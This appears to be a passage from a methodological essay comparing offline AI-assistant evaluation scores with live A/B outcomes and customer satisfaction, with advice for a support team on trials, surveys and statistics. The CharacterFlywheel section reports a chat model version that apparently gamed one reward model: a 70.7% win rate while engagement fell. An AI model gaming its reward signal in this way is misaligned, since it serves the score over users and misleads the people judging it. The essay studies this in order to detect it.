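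The formula yields a *call* only when the direction of the effect looks reasonably certain. Li and colleagues resample the test cases 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the predicted effect, and count a call if the whole interval is above or below zero. They treat the A/B test the same way, so a result is clear only if its confidence interval excludes zero. A call is correct if it matches a clear result. A *wrong-direction call* predicts a gain where the A/B test found a clear loss, or the reverse. The summary score is

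F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (all calls + all clear results)

This falls when the A/B test doesn't confirm a call, and also when the formula misses a clear result.

Li and colleagues fitted the formula to earlier experiments, then applied it unchanged to two later batches. The second batch had 113 comparisons from eight experiments, and 68 of them had clear results. The formula made 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct and none were in the wrong direction. The other 17 were on comparisons without a clear result. Its F1 was 81.1%. The raw classifier score, without the formula, made 72 predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction. Its F1 was 34.3%, and a team that followed it would have backed the worse version more often than the better one.

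### How much the tier label contributed

All 31 wrong-direction calls came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. One input to the formula is a label for whether the candidate model's tier is above, below or the same as the control's.

| Comparisons in the second batch | Clear results | F1 with the formula | F1 of the raw classifier | Raw calls in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
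| Different tiers (35) | 35 | 97.1% | 3.0% | 31 |
| Same tier (78) | 33 | 66.7% | 63.0% | 0 |
| All (113) | 68 | 81.1% | 34.3% | 31 |

In all 22 comparisons between tiers in the first batch, the classifier scored the candidate above the control, but engagement fell. Adding the tier label to the formula changed its predicted direction from wrong to right in all 22. A team knows the tier before it runs any test, so much of the improvement from 34.3% to 81.1% comes from information that doesn't require reading the assistant's answers.

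The classifier is still useful, though. On 84 earlier comparisons, a formula with only the tier label had an F1 of 48.2%, one with only the classifier had 63.9%, and one with both had 77.7%. Li and colleagues don't publish the formula's coefficients. Besides the classifier, the only input they name is the tier label, but their appendix indicates that the formula also uses answer length and formatting. Other companies therefore can't reuse the formula or check how much it depends on these features.

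If the support team's versions A and B run on similar models, the same-tier results are the relevant ones. In those comparisons, the formula led the raw classifier by 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11 points when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments. Across both later batches, the formula made 54 same-tier calls. The A/B tests confirmed 25 of them, clearly contradicted none, and found no clear effect for the other 29. A predictor like this could help a team decide which versions to test first, as Li and colleagues recommend, but with more than half of its same-tier calls unconfirmed, it would be a poor substitute for the test.

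The raw classifier also made fewer wrong-direction calls when it could abstain. On the 286 earliest comparisons, it made 8, compared with 18 when Li and colleagues forced it to choose every time.

Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment began, which is a strength, but they chose the analysis afterwards, including the split by tier. They also measured engagement, which may or may not reflect satisfaction.

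### Win rates that did not predict engagement

Li and colleagues also tested five other evaluators that teams at Meta were already using, some model-based and some rule-based. On a shared set of 157 comparisons from seven experiments, the calibrated formula had an F1 of 72.4% and the raw classifier had 55.0%. The other five had 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%.

The best two used net win rates, and their F1 scores of 46.7% and 45.8% were hardly better than guessing. A net win rate is usually the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so version B's would be 56 − 44, or 12 points. The published percentages imply that 122 of the 157 comparisons had a clear result. Someone who guessed a direction at random every time would be right about 61 times, for an F1 of about 44%.

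There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this result. Li and colleagues took both win rates from screenshots using text-recognition software, and call the figures approximate. The win rates may also have measured something that users value but that doesn't bring them back within a week. The result suggests that a win rate is a poor predictor of engagement, but it is little evidence about whether a win rate can predict satisfaction.

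In another Meta product, a very high win rate preceded a fall in engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models to predict which of two responses annotators would find more engaging, then trained each new chat model to produce responses that the reward models scored highly. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement in week-long A/B tests.

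The exception was version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But *engagement depth*, the average amount of use among people who used the product, fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12's responses higher only 43.7% of the time.

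Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model instead of satisfying users. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The 65% threshold is based on one failure and three later successes, which is too little evidence for another company to adopt it. But if the support team repeatedly rewrote B's instructions to win more comparisons, a rise from 56% to 70% under the same judge could be suspicious.

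### Twenty versions of GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's two-phase effort to replace three models with one. The team ran full A/B tests on 20 candidates and compared the results with five offline benchmarks.

The table gives some of the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the candidates. "Retained code" is the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds. The judge's ratio is the share of suggestions a language model predicted programmers would accept, divided by the share it predicted they would reject.

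| Offline measure | Live outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accept-to-reject ratio | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Judge's accept-to-reject ratio | Retained code | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Number of responses with no suggestion | Retained code | 0.24 | −0.31 |

The first row is the most encouraging, because candidates the judge rated better had fewer dismissals in both phases. But each correlation is based on only eight to ten candidates. The 95% interval for −0.71 runs from −0.95 to −0.09, and the one for −0.45 runs from −0.92 to +0.34. None of the correlations was statistically significant after Gong and colleagues corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

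The other rows show that a score with a fitting name can still be a poor guide to user behavior. Candidates with higher scores on the simulated sessions had more dismissals, probably because the benchmark partly rewards frequent suggestions, and programmers who see more suggestions dismiss more of them. Declining to make a suggestion was associated with more retained code in Phase 1 but less in Phase 2. With so few candidates, this reversal could be due to chance. It could also be real, because Phase 2 added completion of the current line, where declining means missing more opportunities. Either way, the Phase 1 pattern would not have been a good basis for choosing a Phase 2 model.

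Two early candidate models met the numerical criteria offline and in a live A/B test. When people at Microsoft tested them further, they found that the models made suggestions too often, duplicated code and inserted code in the wrong place. For example, a model might write a new password field correctly but put it before the email field instead of after it. The A/B test measured how often programmers accepted and dismissed suggestions and how much code they kept. Averages like these can look normal even when a model occasionally makes a very annoying mistake.

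Gong and colleagues responded by collecting 19 cases that every candidate should handle, based on failures they had seen. Among nine Phase 2 candidates, the number of cases passed barely correlated with retained code (0.13). The team had already used the cases to screen out weak models, so the remaining candidates had similar scores. Teams can use a short list of known faults to block a bad release, even if the list can't rank the versions that pass.

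The experiments also showed that changing the interface can affect how users respond, which scores of the model's text can't measure. When a programmer ignored a suggestion, the editor could show it again in another form. Stopping this reduced dismissals by 22.4% with the same model. For a support assistant, a similar change might be moving the button for reaching a human agent. Customers could be much happier, but the judge's grades for the answers would stay the same.

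### Explanations at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large live experiment but doesn't use it to test whether scores predict outcomes. Netflix used a language model to write short explanations of its recommendations, such as a line comparing a film with one the member had watched. An LLM judge checked each explanation against three required criteria and sent failures back with a reason. If an explanation still failed after three retries, Netflix dropped it.

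The A/B test lasted five weeks and included tens of millions of members on the mobile app. Explanations increased viewing of titles that members hadn't watched before by 0.2%, and sessions in which they found something to play by 0.3%. Both gains are relative, so if half of all sessions had ended with something to play, a 0.3% gain would raise that share to 50.15%. Detecting an effect this small requires a very large number of users, although Netflix considers it meaningful for a single feature.

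The control group saw no explanations, so the experiment shows that having explanations helped a little, but not how much of the benefit came from the judge. To find out, Netflix would have needed a third group that saw explanations the judge hadn't checked. Kong and colleagues write that close agreement between the judge and people is "necessary" for explanations to benefit users but not "sufficient". It is sensible to say that agreement isn't sufficient, but the experiment can't establish that it's necessary without that third group.

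Their weekly checks give better evidence that a judge can agree with people and still miss problems. At least three people rated each of about 300 explanations a week, and throughout the test the judge agreed with the majority about as well as individual raters did. But reviewers kept finding explanations that met every required criterion and were still confusing or odd. Other explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. The company had to change the criteria because the judge was already applying them correctly.

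### Asking a bank's customers

The study closest to the support team's situation comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents. The main one helps customers who ask where their bank card is. The researchers compared a basic version of this agent, V0, with ten later versions in live tests. V0 could search help documents and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also track deliveries and issue replacement cards.

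The outcome was *transactional net promoter score*, or tNPS, which comes from asking customers immediately after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. The score is usually the percentage who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. For example, it would rise from 0 to 37 if the share of high answers grew from 40% to 60% and the share of low answers fell from 40% to 23%. A gain of 37 points therefore doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

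The best card-delivery versions raised tNPS by 37 points over V0, and the share of customers served without a human agent rose by 29 points. A company can improve its AI agent's ratings by transferring difficult or frustrated customers to people. The card agent did transfer frustrated customers, but it kept more customers overall, so transfers alone are unlikely to explain the gain in tNPS.

Gupta and colleagues plotted each version's change in tNPS against its change in the average failure rate that judges found offline. Versions 8 and 10 had the largest falls in failure rate, about 20 to 25 points, and the largest gains in tNPS. Version 6 improved little on either measure. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and with ten versions any coefficient would have a wide confidence interval.

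The differences between these versions were also large. An agent that can send a replacement card will fail fewer checks and please more customers than one that can only quote help pages. The results are good evidence that the judges tracked major improvements, but they don't show whether the judges could detect the difference between two prompts with the same tools. Gupta and colleagues had used the judges' scores to drop weak versions, so the plot omits any dropped version that customers might have liked better than the judges did.

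Results from the other agents suggest that the relationship between failure rate and tNPS doesn't transfer between tasks. On the card agent, the failure rate fell by 20 to 25 points and tNPS rose by 37, or about 1.6 points for each point of failure rate. At that rate, the debt-management agent's 3.5-point fall would have raised tNPS by about 6 points, but it rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points on two criteria, which would have raised tNPS by about 20, but it rose by only 4.5. Some difference is expected because each agent had its own criteria and starting point, so a support team can't assume that a rule fitted to delivery questions will work for billing disputes.

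tNPS also shares the weakness of other ratings collected straight after a conversation, because customers answer before they know whether the card has arrived.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Difference between versions | Live outcome | How well scores predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Models and prompts | Engagement over seven days | Very well between model tiers with a tier label, moderately within a tier |
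| Nie and colleagues | Successive trained models | Engagement over seven days | Win rates usually above 50% when engagement rose, but highest for the one failure |
| Gong and colleagues | Trained models and editor settings | Suggestions accepted, dismissed and kept | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Kong and colleagues | Explanations or none | Viewing | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | New tools, instructions and models | Customers' tNPS and share served without a person | Apparently well for large changes, with no coefficient given |

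The stronger results mostly come from large differences between versions, such as when one uses a model from another tier or can take actions the other can't. This is partly because a large effect stands out from the noise in both the score and the A/B test. But large differences are also the ones a team can most easily see without a score.

Only Gupta and colleagues used customers' own opinions as a main outcome for every version. They measured likelihood to recommend, which isn't quite the same as satisfaction with a request but does come from the person who made the request. Gong and colleagues sent a survey to about 200 active internal users, all of whom had the new Copilot model. Of the 25 who replied, 3 thought suggestions had improved on previous weeks and 22 noticed no difference. The survey also asked for a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't report the ratings.

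None of these studies shows whether a judge's score can predict which of two similar versions will satisfy customers more. Li and colleagues tested similar versions but measured engagement. Gupta and colleagues did ask customers, but the versions they tested were very different. The support team therefore can't use these studies to determine whether B's 0.2-point lead means customers will be more satisfied with it.

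All five papers also come from companies writing about their own products, and companies choose what to publish. Suppose 20 companies each compared a useless score with live results for ten versions of a product. On average, one of them would find a correlation of 0.55 or higher by chance, and that company would have the most appealing result to publish. Companies can also select results within a paper. Kong and colleagues say they report only the outcomes they considered most relevant to helping members discover titles. Gupta and colleagues present five agents, all of which improved tNPS, but don't say whether others failed.

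The unflattering results deserve more trust for the same reason. Meta had little to gain from publishing 31 cases where its own classifier predicted the wrong direction, and Microsoft had little to gain from publishing correlations that were not statistically significant.

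## Designing an evaluation around users

The published experiments don't answer the support team's question, so the team has to test both versions with its own customers. This takes more effort than running both versions on stored requests or having a language model play the customer, but three studies show what those easier tests can miss.

### What changes when people take part

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants read about an everyday medical problem, then said which conditions might explain it and what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama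 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the level of care, and better at naming conditions.

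Participants left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their answer. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to contain a relevant one.

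The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't really ill. Current models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, but a high score on complete descriptions still doesn't show how well an assistant handles incomplete ones. For example, a customer who writes "something's wrong with my bill" may never mention being charged twice.

One version's lead over another can also change when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test of language models. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question 50 times. Paid participants answered the same questions with help from one of the models and earned an extra ten cents for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations between participants and the models.

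When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person entering the question almost word for word and accepting the model's answer. In other conversations, people asked a related question or left out a number the model needed. People also corrected some of the models' mistakes, particularly Llama's. These were quiz questions and both models are now old, but B's lead on 1,000 stored requests could shrink in the same way once customers type their own.

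Simulated users were a poor replacement for real ones. Chang and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o to play the user, and its accuracy on each question correlated with real users' accuracy at about 0.4. The chatbots' accuracy without any user correlated more strongly, at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. Training the simulator on real conversations raised its correlations to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, which for Llama was only slightly better than using no simulated user.

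*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they imitated. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, based on a profile the person had supplied. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the people did. But they identified a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Letting GPT-4o read the person's real conversations raised this to 40%. For comparison, people's highest-rated chatbot was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time.

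The simulated users also ranked the chatbot listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%, while people slightly preferred the one listed last. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it reversed the order of the top two chatbots, which people had rated almost equally. A and B are probably about as close as those two. A newer simulator might do better than GPT-4o, but the team would have to compare it with real customers to find out.

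### Name the decision and the outcome

The team should start by writing down what it will do with the results. For a support desk, the main outcome could be the share of customers whose problem is solved within seven days, according to company records, with satisfaction as a secondary outcome. If the company has no such records, satisfaction may have to be the main outcome.

The team also needs to choose the smallest difference that would change its decision. It might agree to release B if customers are more satisfied, unless task success falls by 3 points or B misstates prices and deadlines more often than A.

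A team can quickly test the rule by showing colleagues invented results, such as higher satisfaction with fewer problems solved, and asking what they would do. If their answers differ, the rule is too vague. If they would release B whatever the results, the team doesn't need the evaluation.

### Sample real requests by customer and by stakes

Next, the team draws requests from its support log. A random sample would contain mostly routine questions and few about refunds or contracts, where mistakes harm customers most. The team can take extra requests from those categories if it then weights the results by each category's share of traffic. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are high-stakes, and the team samples 500 of each. If B solves 85% of the routine requests and 60% of the high-stakes ones, the unweighted average is 72.5%, but the rate for actual traffic is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 ×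 60%, or 82.5%. The team should also report the 60%, because poor results on high-stakes requests barely lower the weighted average.

The mix of requests also varies between groups of users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. General health information made up 28% of health conversations in one country and 49% in another. The share of high-risk answers rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria only. People may have asked newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it does mean that a team can't assume an upgrade has made real conversations safer.

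The team should keep customers' original wording. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between test cases that someone has already worded clearly and the accounts patients give. Tidying up the support log would create the same gap. If the sampled messages are longer, better spelled or more complete than recent real ones, the sampling has gone wrong.

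The team can run the detector and the judge on stored messages, but the people who wrote those messages can't rate B's answers as part of a conversation, because they never had one with B. To get those ratings, the team can invite customers with open problems to a trial, randomly assign each to A or B, and keep a human agent available to correct mistakes.

### Ask the person who made the request

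After each conversation in the trial, the customer answers three questions:

- How well did the assistant do what you wanted, from 1 to 5?
- Is your problem solved (yes, no, or too early to tell)?
- Did you believe what the assistant told you?

Keeping these separate lets the team distinguish a customer who is unhappy with a correct refusal from one who is happy with a false promise. Customers whose refund hasn't arrived can choose "too early to tell" instead of guessing.

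Ratings tend to be generous. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chat they had just finished. People often gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but the scores a model derived from the same interviews were more spread out and included many 1s and 2s. The derived scores might be too harsh, but the interviews turned up complaints that a 5 would have hidden. If nearly everyone in the trial gives a 5, the team should add an open question, such as "What would have made this better?"

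The question about belief is there because customers' sense of accuracy affects their satisfaction even when it is mistaken. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found a correlation of 0.63 between satisfaction and how correct people thought an answer was. In the same part of the study, the flaws researchers put into the answers had no significant effect on people's ratings. Similarly, in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' medical answers clearly above others, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably. Both groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence.

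### A questionnaire about perceived reliability

A team that wants more detail than one question about belief could use the ten-item questionnaire that Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) propose in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. It covers factual accuracy, sources, logic, whether false statements are easy to recognise, and whether the user can get the system to correct itself. Each topic has one positive and one negative statement, and people respond to both on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a topic is

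(response to the positive statement − response to the negative statement) ÷ 4

If someone agrees (+1) that the response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees (−2) that the system often made things up, their score for that topic is (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

Müller and colleagues tested the scale on 193 people, who each tried two of five chatbots. Participants asked about subjects they knew and also asked trick questions, such as ones about people who don't exist. Those who answered some of the ten items favourably tended to answer the rest favourably too. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.87, where 0.8 or more is conventionally good. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy but 0.09 for how easily people could recognise false statements, so participants were more worried about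 spotting errors than about how many there were.

Nobody has yet compared the scale with measured errors, and Müller and colleagues say it records perceived reliability and doesn't detect hallucinations. They propose a study of at least 200 conversations in which experts also check the facts. They say the scale should be renamed or restructured if its correlation with factual accuracy is below 0.20.

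Some of the wording is also a problem. The item "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize" makes little sense to a customer who noticed nothing false. People in the validation study were looking for errors in subjects they knew well, so they could answer it more easily than a customer could after an ordinary support conversation. Ten items are also probably too many for routine surveys. The support team could use the scale in a small trial to learn why customers distrust B, but a high score wouldn't be evidence that B is accurate.

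### Check the answers separately

Reviewers who haven't seen the customers' ratings, and don't know which version wrote each answer, now compare the answers with company records. The team needs both their findings and the question about belief to count the customers who believed a false statement. Suppose 300 customers try each version, and the reviewers find false statements in 36 of A's conversations and 24 of B's, the same 12% and 8% as before. If customers believed the false statements in 18 of A's conversations and 20 of B's, B made fewer errors but misled slightly more people.

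*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) combined users' ratings with independent checks in a live product. People preparing for a medical appointment were given one of two assistants in Google's health app. Both ran on the same model, but one had minimal instructions and the other had instructions that took users through a series of steps. Among people who answered the survey, 74% of those who used the structured assistant were satisfied, compared with 62% of those who used the basic one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged 67% of the structured assistant's completed conversations comprehensive, compared with 51% of the basic one's. Users can therefore notice a change in instructions alone, at least when it is this large.

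The researchers found no significant correlation between the users' ratings and the clinicians', and concluded that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. The conclusion is sensible, but this test supports it only weakly. They tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so a weaker relationship could have gone undetected. The clinicians also rated more than 90% of conversations favourably on safety and on appropriateness, which left little variation for the users' ratings to correlate with.

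Clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, although 42% of conversations had ended early. The support team should include abandoned conversations in its review, since customers may have left because of a bad answer. The team should also question the results if reviewers pass almost everything or can guess which version they are reading.

### Ask again after customers have acted

The team should send the second survey once customers can know the result. That might be ten days after the conversation for a refund that takes five working days, or it could be a month for advice about a contract. In this survey, the team repeats the satisfaction question and asks whether anything the assistant said turned out to be wrong.

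Most people won't reply to a survey sent weeks after the conversation. Tan and colleagues had 866 conversations to follow up, and collected 460 surveys immediately afterwards but only 95 after 14 days. Of those 95 people, 59 had seen a clinician by then, and only 13 of the 59 had used the basic assistant. Among the 59, 78% of the structured group and 69% of the basic group said the appointment had matched what the assistant led them to expect, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

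The support team can partly make up for missing survey replies with company records, which show whether a refund arrived. It should also compare the first ratings of people who replied to the second survey with those of people who didn't. If the people who replied were much happier from the start, an improvement between the two surveys may only reflect who answered.

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) suggests another check for customer service. A language model reads every transcript and predicts a satisfaction score, and the team compares the predictions for customers who returned a survey with those for customers who didn't. This gives the team some information about the nonrespondents, but that information is only as good as the model's predictions.

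### Run the live experiment

The trial can reveal serious problems, but it is too small to settle a close contest. With 300 customers per version and task success around 80%, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points. The number of customers needed to detect a difference *d* when the success rate is *p* is approximately

customers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

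The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. For a 3-point change from 80%,

7.84 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,800

so the experiment needs about 5,600 customers in all. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the number. These figures assume that the team learns the outcome for everyone, which is realistic if it comes from company records. If the outcome is instead the share of customers who say they are satisfied, and only 17% reply, as in Ferreira and colleagues' study, the team would need about 16,500 customers per version to get 2,800 replies.

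The team should assign each customer to one version of the assistant, so that someone who comes back about the same refund gets the same version. It should also fix the length of the experiment in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive much more likely.

If 5,600 customers are supposed to be divided equally between two groups, chance will rarely put more than about 2,875 in one of them, so a group of 2,950 would suggest a fault in the assignment or the records. Removing people after assignment can cause a similar problem. Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, off topic, outside the intended route or from ineligible people. They kept 46% of conversations with the structured assistant but only 37% of those with the basic one. An assistant can influence whether a conversation stays on topic, so the remaining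 groups may not have been fully comparable. Appointments with specialists made up 35% of one group and 23% of the other. To avoid this problem, the support team should count every customer who was assigned a version and opened the assistant.

### Who presses the thumbs-up button

Once B is live, the easiest feedback to collect comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but few people use them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google and found feedback on 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users rated fewer than 2% of the reports an AI research assistant wrote.

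People who respond may also differ from those who don't. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, warns that some types of users give feedback more often than others, and that people who do certain tasks may be more critical. Sharma and colleagues report that about 76% of the rated answers in their data on Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November, but they caution against treating such figures as rates for ordinary conversations and consider trends within the rated data more informative. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81% of people who finished a long survey about chatbots used them daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the people who stopped partway had rated it.

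Weighting can correct for differences the team knows about. Suppose daily users are 30% of customers but give 80% of the ratings, and they average 4.4 while everyone else averages 3.4. The raw average is 4.2, but weighting each group by its share of customers gives 3.7. *USM* (2024) takes this further for a recommendation service by modelling how likely each user is to submit a survey. Weighting works only if the people who respond resemble those in the same group who don't. An annoyed daily user may be more likely to leave a rating than a contented one, and weighting by frequency of use would not fix that.

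### Repeat questions, hand-offs and return visits

Customers' behaviour can be observed in far more conversations than they rate, but it is harder to interpret than ratings. A customer who asks a second question may be repeating one that B failed to answer, or may have moved on to the next step. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, positive ones about 6, and neutral ones about 4. Long conversations were therefore more likely to be frustrating, but length did not rise steadily as tone worsened.

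Return visits are just as ambiguous a sign of satisfaction. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers' average tone correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they came back in the following weeks. Users of the scientific research assistant returned 62% of the time after reports that a judge considered high quality and 55% of the time after low-quality ones. In Kirk and colleagues' data, the chatbot a person spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

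Hand-offs to a human agent, like refusals, are not always failures. The team can read a random sample of each, separately for A and B, to find out how many were. If A and B had the same hand-off rate, but 70 of 100 hand-offs by A were necessary and only 40 of 100 by B, then B would be making unnecessary hand-offs at twice the rate of A. It also helps to separate customers who return about the same problem within seven days from those who return with a new one.

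### Correcting the judge with customers' ratings

The judge can score every conversation, while only some customers will rate theirs. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that uses the ratings to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge labels each of B's 10,000 conversations as satisfying or not and finds that 0.82 of them are. The team obtains ratings from the customers in a random 400 of these conversations. On those 400, the judge's figure is 0.80, but only 0.71 of the customers say they were satisfied. The judge was 0.09 too generous, so the corrected estimate is

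0.82 + (0.71 − 0.80) = 0.73

The result is slightly above the customers' own 0.71 because the judge rated the 400 conversations a little lower than the full 10,000, and the method adjusts for this difference.

The judge helps more when it agrees with individual customers more often. If it agrees with 85% of the 400, the 95% confidence interval is 0.73 plus or minus about 0.038, a modest improvement on the plus or minus 0.044 from the 400 ratings alone. If agreement falls below about 79%, this simple form of the method is less precise than using the ratings alone. More refined forms avoid that by giving a poor judge less weight.

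The method assumes that the 400 rated conversations are a random sample of the 10,000. If the team picks 400 at random but only 68 customers reply, it has 68 self-selected ratings. Inviting more people until 400 reply would still produce a self-selected sample. If satisfied customers are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, a survey could show 71% satisfaction when only 55% of customers are satisfied. The team can compare the judge's average score for people who replied with its average for everyone. A large gap would suggest bias, but a small one wouldn't rule it out, because the judge's scores may not reflect whatever made the other customers unhappy. Phoning a random sample of people who didn't reply is a better check.

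As with the detector, A and B need separate corrections. With 400 ratings for each version and 85% agreement, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 points. That is too wide for a decision that depends on a 3-point difference, so the corrected figures are more useful for tracking satisfaction with one version than for choosing between versions with similar scores.

### What each score may decide

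No automated score is enough on its own to show that customers will be more satisfied with B, but scores can support smaller decisions once the team has checked them. Bodhwani and colleagues advise repeating a full check when something specific changes, instead of on fixed dates, and this applies to all of the scores. A team that releases changes based on a score alone also needs to audit those changes at random.

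| Score | Decision it may support | Evidence the team needs first | Reasons for a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Hold back a version that misstates prices, deadlines or eligibility | Human labels on flagged and passed answers from both versions, with a stated denominator | New model, prompt or detector; changed policies or help pages |
| Content-quality score | Reject a clearly broken draft; choose conversations to read | Comparison with ratings from the customers who asked, for each kind of request | New judge or rubric; new customer groups or types of request |
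| Pairwise win rate | Choose which drafts to put in a customer trial | Tests for answer order, length and self-preference; customers' own choices on a sample | Repeated rewriting against the same judge; a sudden jump in the rate |
| Simulated customers' ratings | Find breakdowns before anyone uses the version | Comparison with real customers on earlier versions | New simulator; new tasks; two versions with similar results |
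| Judge's average corrected with customers' ratings | Track satisfaction with a version that is already live | A random sample with a high reply rate, for each version separately | New judge or version; a change in who replies |
| Change in a score that has predicted past experiments | Release a routine change without waiting for an A/B test | Enough past A/B tests of the same kind of change, analysed with allowance for noise | A new kind of change; audits that find no benefit; a gain larger than any in the log |
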